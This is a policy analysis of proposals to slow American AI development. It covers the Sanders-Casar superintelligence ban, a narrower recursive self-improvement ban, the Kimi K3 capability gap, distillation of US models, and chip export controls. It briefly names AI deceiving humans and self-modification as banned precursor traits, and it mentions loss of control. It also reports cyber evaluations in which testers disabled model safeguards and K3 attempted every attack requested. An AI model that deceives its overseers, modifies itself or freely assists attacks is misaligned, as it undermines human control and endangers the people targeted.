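In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a much more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It treats three groups of systems differently. The table draws on Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

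| System | Definition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban on building or deploying it |
| System with a "precursor characteristic" | Has any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, including six that the bill lists | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, even inside a company |
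| Advanced AI | Took 10^25 or more computing operations to train | Immediate pause until a new department has its staff and has set clear rules |

The listed precursor traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

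The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. After the pause, a company would need a charter to build advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", as Sanders and Casar call it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

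Unlike a data-centre moratorium, the pause would affect frontier AI development from the first day. Its threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so it would cover every leading American developer. Less work would move abroad than under a moratorium, because the ban on funding precursor systems would make it risky for an American company to pay for the same work in Abu Dhabi. Researchers could still emigrate and work for foreign companies.

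The length of the pause depends on how fast the federal government can set up a department. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and took another year and a half to issue its main mortgage rules. A similar pace would mean a pause of about two and a half years. If China is six months behind and there is no spillover, the world would reach a given capability six months later than it otherwise would, and China would get there two years before the United States. Of the American measures considered so far, this one gives the argument from China its strongest support. The two countries would tie if the spillover share were 0.8.

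The permanent ban has the same limitation. If the United States never builds superintelligence and China does, the ban delays it by the original gap between the two countries plus however long China takes to make up for the missing American research. The sponsors know this, because the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. But the domestic pause would not wait for those agreements. When people in the industry objected to this, Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His reply is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the objection about China.

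In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, supports an AI agency but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. He accepts that a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary. Other critics object to losing the benefits of more capable AI, which ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, says could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI systems. Any slowdown long enough to help with safety would still delay those benefits, whatever China does.

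Reason's objection to the definitions is harder to dismiss. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both abilities as precursor traits. Read literally, the bill would therefore prohibit American companies from even possessing models they already sell. That would hurt the American position more than a pause would, because American developers would lose tools they use every day while Chinese developers kept theirs. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests the sponsors expect companies to modify some models instead of destroying them. Congress could fix the definitions by tying each trait to a measured level of ability, but until it does, the criticism is right. The vagueness matters more because the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations,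 so cautious companies would probably avoid much work that a court would allow.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress that received it, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The Democratic victories in November make a hearing more likely, but Trump could veto the bill, and few Republicans seem likely to help override him. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. If the lead is that large, the country can pause for longer than opponents of a pause admit and still be ahead.

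### Banning only recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar told an interviewer that a narrower measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, would be important in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced plans for a bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026).

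A ban like this would target the process that could turn a short lead into a decisive one, while leaving companies free to sell their existing models. It might also slow their progress considerably. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. If a ban removed only that contribution, the pace would fall by between a quarter and a half. China, if it carried on as before, would then take one to two years to close a six-month lead. These figures come from one company. A complete ban could slow progress more, because AI was already helping researchers during the earlier period.

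Congress would first have to decide what to ban. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Engineers already use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so a law prohibiting all of this would stop ordinary software work at AI companies. If the law prohibited only fully automated research, companies could easily evade it by having a person approve each step. A limit on the compute that AI systems may use for research without close supervision might work better, but inspectors would need access to the companies' internal records to enforce it.

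## Kimi K3: how much Chinese progress depends on American models

How much room the United States has to slow AI development depends equally on how far behind China is and on how much China's progress relies on American work. Several groups have measured the gap, but almost nobody has measured the reliance. The best recent evidence on both concerns Kimi K3, a language model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026.

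### K3 and the DeepSeek precedent

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, making it the largest open-weight model so far. It divides most of them into 896 groups called experts and uses only 16 for any one piece of text, so it takes far less computing to run than if it used them all, though it is still much too big for a laptop. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the license requires larger companies that sell access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

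Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the best American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat the others it had tested. Some coverage was less careful. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks", and an Axios headline said China had just erased America's lead. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the headline relied on a single ranking, from the comparison site Arena. An earlier Axios story, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), had warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 would perform in real work.

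Another Chinese company, DeepSeek, caused a similar alarm in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned through problems before answering. American technology shares fell, and many people called the release a Sputnik moment. In thezvi's view, they misread it. They compared the computing cost of one DeepSeek model, about $5.6 million, with the entire budgets of American companies. They were also impressed by a free app that showed the model's reasoning, at a time when American developers hid the reasoning of their own models. New American models restored a clear lead within two weeks, and thezvi thinks DeepSeek had been about eight months behind all along.

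K3 may be a more serious commercial rival than R1 was, even though it was less of a surprise. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says DeepSeek succeeded with R1 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, while Moonshot succeeded with K3 by scaling up known methods well.

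### How far behind K3 was

The most careful test of K3 came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. The first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches.

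K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) also reported these figures in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such work, scored 24.4%. The final stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The American models completed this stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 completed it for none.

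In the second experiment, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. The network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so completing the attack does not mean that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

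The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. For a criminal choosing between the public versions, the gap may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest, because the stronger American models may refuse to help.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), takes the results to mean that K3 was about six months behind in cyber ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a preliminary, unofficial calculation that thezvi cites, K3's score on this index was between those of two Claude models from earlier in 2026, also about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. That score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which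 makes a sudden leap seem unlikely.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a smaller estimate from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months using data up to September 1. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI had also estimated four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy, but the agreement with Epoch makes the number more believable.

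AISI has tracked the same gap on cyber tasks. In July 2026, it explained that its tests include short exercises in particular skills, at four levels of difficulty, and long attacks on simulated networks. Before testing K3, it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI published the latest evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in December. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, although the models that anyone can download are now considerably more dangerous.

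| Evaluation | Tasks | Gap | American models counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Building exploits; attacking a simulated network | About six months, by McGuire's reading | Unnamed leading models that also have public versions |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, July (unofficial) | Many benchmarks combined | About six months | Models with published scores |
| AISI, July, before K3 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Four to seven months | The closed frontier by release date |
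| Mozilla, September | Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Models with METR results |
| AISI, December | Three new simulated networks | Four months by release date, five by open weights | Mythos 5, although Anthropic had a stronger model by then |

None of these evaluations counts a model that an American company has finished but kept entirely to itself.

The gap may soon widen. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This forecast combines the effects of losing chips and losing access to American models.

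### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the smallest estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3% by October. But the gap was much larger on ExploitBench, a harder test, where K3 scored less than half as much as the American leaders that summer.

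Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models in particular. Moonshot ran all of its published tests at the maximum effort setting, where the model spends longest on each answer. The AI researcher Gavin Leech suggests on the blog gleech that Chinese models may do less well on tasks unlike those they trained on, and cites one whose scores fell on new questions.

Estimates of the gap also depend on which release dates are compared. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol only seven days before K3, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before. If K3 matched those models, China is a few weeks behind, but counting from the last American model that K3 clearly equaled gives a gap of several months. The gap also appears to grow by a day for every day without a Chinese release and shrink when one arrives, so estimates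 made just after a Chinese launch tend to be low.

Unreleased models can make an even bigger difference. A forum post from before K3, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at less than two months based on the release dates of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Kimi K2.6 (April). But Anthropic already had the much stronger Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. Counting Mythos raised the post's estimate to about six months.

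The same gap in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the leading model can do tasks about twice as long as a rival four months behind can, and almost three times as long as one six months behind. The gap in ability may therefore have grown since 2025 even though the gap in months has shrunk.

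A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that released Chinese models are four to seven months behind released American ones, and the gap is somewhat larger if American companies have stronger models in private. This is close to the six months used in the delay model, but it applies when American companies are releasing new models as fast as they can.

### What China would lose in a slowdown

In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that people who want American companies to slow down should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if those companies did so without a deal with China. They divided the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation,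 purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, and Chinese engineers' use of American models in their work.

A training environment is a simulated task with automatic grading, such as repairing a broken program, that a model can practice thousands of times. Companies that build these environments can sell them to developers in both countries.

The division is useful, but the American-derived part is larger than the spillover share. Chips smuggled from the United States would keep working through an American pause, and smugglers might find them easier to get if American companies bought fewer. Purchased environments would keep working too, although their makers might improve them more slowly once their biggest customers stopped training new models.

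A pause would do more to reduce the supply of new things to copy. Chinese developers could keep distilling the models American companies already offer, and their engineers could keep writing code with Claude, but they would get no better models for either purpose. Spies would find fewer new methods to steal, unless American companies continued their research while training was paused. These losses would be small at first and grow as the pause went on.

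Of the American-derived inputs, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to prevent. Preventing it would put China further behind but also make China less dependent on the American frontier, and these effects partly cancel out. If blocking distillation lengthened the gap from six months to nine but cut the spillover share from 0.5 to 0.25, the United States could still pause for only 12 months before losing the lead. Supporters of a slowdown therefore can't count the full benefit of cutting China off from American models while also assuming that China will stall without them.

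Opponents of a slowdown have the reverse problem. mtslive notes in *America First* that some who warn that China would overtake a slower United States also claim that China advances by copying American models. If China copies that much, a pause in the United States would slow China too, perhaps enough to make a treaty unnecessary. The Trump administration has been especially forceful in accusing China of copying, which weakens its own case against a slowdown.

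### The evidence for distillation

American companies routinely distill their own models, which means training smaller, cheaper models on the answers of larger ones. But their terms of service forbid outsiders from distilling the companies' models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions. The White House repeated the charge in April, in a warning that Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After K3's release, the White House said that Moonshot had trained the model with illicitly obtained American data and with banned chips in Thailand.

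On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broadest accusation, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

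The Chinese government responded on the companies' behalf. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). In September, the foreign ministry called the new charges "groundless" and attributed China's progress to "scientific and technological self-reliance" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). These denials are so general that they do little to rebut an account as specific as Anthropic's.

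So Chinese companies very likely distilled American models on a large scale, but views differ on how much this helped them. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers said there was no evidence for the claims about K3 and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Lambert thinks distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells models that they copy.

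The volume of copying gives some indication of how much distillation helps. If an average exchange with Claude produced 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, shared among three companies. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, but a lot for post-training, when it learns to follow instructions and complete long tasks. Distillation could therefore save a company much of the work of post-training while doing little for pretraining. McGuire similarly says it replaces only part of the training process.

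K3 roughly fits this pattern. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by thezvi, estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the American frontier, and thezvi thinks its post-training was closer, partly because of distillation. But a company short of chips would also tend to be further behind in pretraining, which takes enormous amounts of computing. Moonshot also had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, because the model had been available for only 37 days when K3 came out. It could have used older Claude models for longer.

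McGuire also points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes very much like Fable. This is some evidence of deliberate distillation, but a model could also pick up these habits from the Claude-written text that is now all over the internet.

K3's weakness at hacking might be another sign that it learned from American models. Those models refuse many hacking requests, so a company that relied on copying them would have few good answers to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the low scores. K3's results in biology count against that explanation. Fable refused most of the questions in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgment in computational biology, yet K3 did better on it than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. By October, Moonshot had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, so refusals by American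 models did not hold the company back for long.

In the days after K3's release, Leech roughly estimated how much of its ability came from American models. If the estimate is about right, slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere, according to mtslive. But mtslive calls this speculation and doesn't know how confident Leech is in the estimate. It would help to measure how much each new Chinese model depends on public American ones, as mtslive suggests.

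### Would followers stall without a leader?

The idea of China as a fast follower appeared before K3, in a 2024 forum post, *Gwern on creating your own AI race*, which also contains a contrary report of "quiet confidence" in China that the country could build the data centres and chips it needed. Whether a follower would stall if the leaders paused depends on how it keeps up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with little compute to stay close to richer rivals: invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of their models. An American pause would gradually make the last two less effective but would not affect the first.

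Chinese developers are good at designing models that need less computation. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of text with the others and decide which matter most, and this takes steeply more computation as the text gets longer. An industry analyst told Osmonbekov that Chinese companies had found ways to cut these calculations roughly tenfold because export controls left them short of chips. Moonshot also changed how information passes between a model's layers. In its experiments, the new design matched the standard one's performance with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

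Moonshot says that new designs and better training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, its model from a year earlier. If ten times as much compute yields one to two years of progress, as Scott Alexander assumes, a 2.5-fold gain would yield roughly five to ten months, or two-fifths to four-fifths of a year's progress. The rest would have to come from American models and from more chips, which a pause would not take away. On these figures, the spillover share for Moonshot would be below 0.6, perhaps well below.

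That calculation is very rough, and it relies on Moonshot's own number. It also treats every gain in efficiency as homegrown, although Moonshot may have learned some of the methods from American research or by studying how American models behave. If so, the spillover share could be higher. But China also seems unlikely to continue at full speed with nobody ahead of it. DeepSeek's success with R1 depended on pursuing an idea that OpenAI had just shown to be worth pursuing. A leading company has to use compute on ideas that fail, and Chinese companies have much less of it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the developer of GLM-5.2) combined.

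McGuire thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology, because it has used every available route to stay six to eight months behind. But much of the reliance he describes is on chips, so his argument supports export controls more than it supports the idea that a pause would slow China.

China would probably slow only after it had caught up, so an American pause would reduce the American lead more than if China slowed from the start. Suppose China starts six months behind, catches up at its normal speed, and then continues at half speed. After a 12-month American pause, it would be about three months ahead. If it had moved at half speed throughout, as a steady spillover share of 0.5 implies, the two countries would be tied. The world would still gain time, because a capability that American companies would have reached in month 3 would arrive in month 12. That is a delay of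 nine months, compared with six if China did not slow at all. Dependence on American work may therefore do more to postpone dangerous capabilities than to protect the American lead.

American companies could cut off distillation when the pause began, to make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. This would not take back the answers Chinese companies had already collected, but it could stop them from spending another six months collecting more from the best existing models. This seems a better reason to act against distillation than the hope that China will fall behind permanently.

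If China took the lead, American companies could copy Chinese developers in turn. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers already build products on Chinese open models. According to Asia Society, the programming company Cursor based a model that it presented as its own on Kimi K2.5. Chinese developers also usually publish detailed papers with their models. An American company coming back from a pause could learn a lot from these papers if Chinese companies kept publishing them once they were ahead. They would have less reason to, since openness is most attractive to companies trying to catch up.

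An American slowdown could also apply only to public releases. Distillation requires access to a model, so Chinese developers would learn less from American companies that kept their newest models private. In mtslive's view, this might slow public capabilities everywhere while preserving the American lead. It would also delay misuse by people who depend on models they can buy or download. But if the companies kept improving their private models and used them to automate research, the slowdown would gain no time to prevent loss of control. Keeping models private would also make theft more rewarding, because a single stolen model could contain a year of unreleased progress.

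Withholding models would also distort the usual measures of the American lead. If American companies stopped releasing better models but kept developing them privately, each new Chinese release would appear to close the gap even as the private American models pulled further ahead. Public benchmarks would show the same pattern at first in a genuine pause, when the gap really would be closing, so Congress could not tell the two situations apart from those benchmarks alone.

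## Chip export controls: lengthening the lead by slowing China

Export controls on AI chips are meant to slow Chinese developers, whereas state laws, data-centre moratoria and superintelligence bans slow American ones. If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead, so the United States could slow down for longer and still be first.

The delay model gives a rough estimate of how much time controls could buy. If they put China h months further behind, the longest American delay that keeps the United States first rises from g / (1 − s) to (g + h) / (1 − s). With a six-month gap (g = 6), no spillover (s = 0) and controls that set China back six more months (h = 6), the limit rises from six months to 12. A 12-month American slowdown would then delay the world's first arrival by 12 months instead of six.

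Without an American slowdown, however, the controls gain no time, because the United States still reaches the capability at month 0. The controls directly benefit people who fear domination by China, but they benefit people who fear loss of control only if American developers use the longer lead to slow down.

### From the 2022 ban to the remote access rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. In October 2022 it effectively banned sales to China of the best AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, and of the machines needed to make similar ones. Nvidia then sold China slower versions that stayed just inside the limits, so BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover them. It also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's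 *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

US policy has changed direction several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell China the much more powerful H200 case by case. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, have the chips independently tested in the United States and check who will use them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

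Abandoning the Diffusion Rule also left some exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) said that exports to such subsidiaries had needed licenses all along.

Renting chips was a bigger gap in the controls. BIS had decided in 2009 that giving someone remote use of a computer was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way. The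 House of Representatives had voted 369–22 in January to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

BIS closed much of it with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers of advanced chips anywhere in the world now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

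The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a performance measure, equivalent to about 760 H100s, Nvidia's best chip of 2023. That is far too few to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres count together if a network links them into a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster across several buildings. Separate small sites could still serve customers, because that doesn't require thousands of chips to work on the same task.

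The rule has several exceptions. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. A data centre operator may struggle to tell whether a customer such as ByteDance is using rented chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporters file monthly reports.

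BIS can also grant licenses, so the rule's effect on Chinese developers will depend on how many it grants. Existing data centres without a license have been warned that they will "face future export restrictions". That should worry an operator that wants to keep buying American chips, but it may not deter one that already has all the chips it needs.

### What a shortage of chips does to a developer

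A developer uses chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research (including training) and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. With fewer chips, a developer has to do less of at least one of these.

A training run needs a certain number of computing operations, so half as many chips take twice as long. A company with fewer chips can instead train a smaller model, or use fewer operations and accept a worse one. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported that in July 2026 Moonshot was already looking for more Blackwell chips because it planned to make its next major model, Kimi K4, much larger than K3.

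Export controls also limit experiments, though this effect is less visible. Researchers try many ideas on small models before choosing a design for a large one, and with fewer chips they test fewer ideas. Anthropic argues that clever methods can't make up for a lack of compute, because finding those methods takes compute too.

Chinese developers have nevertheless found ways to save computing power, such as more efficient forms of attention. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan noted that other Chinese companies had adopted DeepSeek's form of attention and that Moonshot's can handle texts of up to a million tokens. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most capable model.

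A chip shortage can lead Chinese researchers to use compute more efficiently without closing the gap with the US, because American companies can adopt the methods they publish and apply them to many more chips.

The chip shortage may be most obvious when companies try to serve customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers four days after it launched K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

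Publishing the weights avoids part of this problem. Anyone outside China can run K3 on American chips without breaking the controls, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread. The controls therefore reduce Moonshot's potential earnings more than the use of its models. They also do little to keep an open-weight model from a terrorist, who needs only enough chips to run one copy.

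### How much compute each country has

Estimates of national compute vary because some count the chips a country's companies own and others count all the chips they can use, including smuggled and rented ones. Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts ownership. A newer Epoch AI estimate uses customs records to trace chips from Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips, as a Taiwanese news report explains (何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Others simply give a ratio between the two countries, including the writer Dan Wang in Hoover Institution's *America and China* and a researcher at the think tank Forethought, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

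| Source | Date | What the estimate covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Leading AI chips by owner | Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's total |
| 何, citing Epoch AI | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips traced through customs records | US acquired 72% of compute, and 78% in the first half of 2026; China has about 10% |
| Parrack | October 2026 | National AI compute | US has 9 times as much as China |
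| Hoover Institution | November 2026 | National compute capacity | US has about 7 times as much |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Forecast if the US tightens its controls | US would have about 11 times as much |

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total computing power. One adds up legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and comes to 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other starts from the work that Chinese AI companies do and comes to 2.8 million. The second estimate's author says it involved a lot of guesswork, but neither author saw the other's number in advance.

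OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than half of either estimate for all of China. It had quadrupled its compute in each of the previous two years.

China's largest sites are also much smaller than America's, which matters because a training run needs many closely connected chips. Satellite images of Huawei's flagship AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, suggest it has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Huawei's site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

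Export controls explain only part of these differences, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Without the controls, Alibaba could buy better chips but would still buy far fewer than Microsoft.

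### What Huawei and SMIC can make

China could make up for the chips it can't import by producing its own. Huawei is its leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes most of them. Jeffrey Kessler, then the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Each was weaker than an H100. OpenAI alone added the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s that year.

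In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each chip is less powerful. Anthropic cites a similar estimate of 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's production grows, as long as Nvidia's grows faster. The comparison with Nvidia leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it understates the American advantage.

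Manufacturing is China's main obstacle. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't sell them to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines, which need more steps to make the same circuit and tend to spoil more chips. China also can't yet produce enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip and supplies it with data.

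Huawei has brought forward its plans for new chips, and Somala and Bye expect its products to improve substantially by 2030. They still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by then, because the controls restrict what it most needs in order to expand. The controls on chipmaking machines are therefore especially valuable over the long term, since relaxing them would help China make its own chips well into the 2030s, whereas relaxing the controls on chips gives it more compute this year.

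### Anthropic's claim of a 12-to-24-month lead

*2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, ends China's access to chips through foreign data centres, prevents distillation and promotes exports of American AI. By 2028 its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and China has nothing similar to a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models remain only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

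Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first outcome. Its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and Chinese companies that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips don't bid up the price. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China. The claim needs checking against other evidence, which partly supports it.

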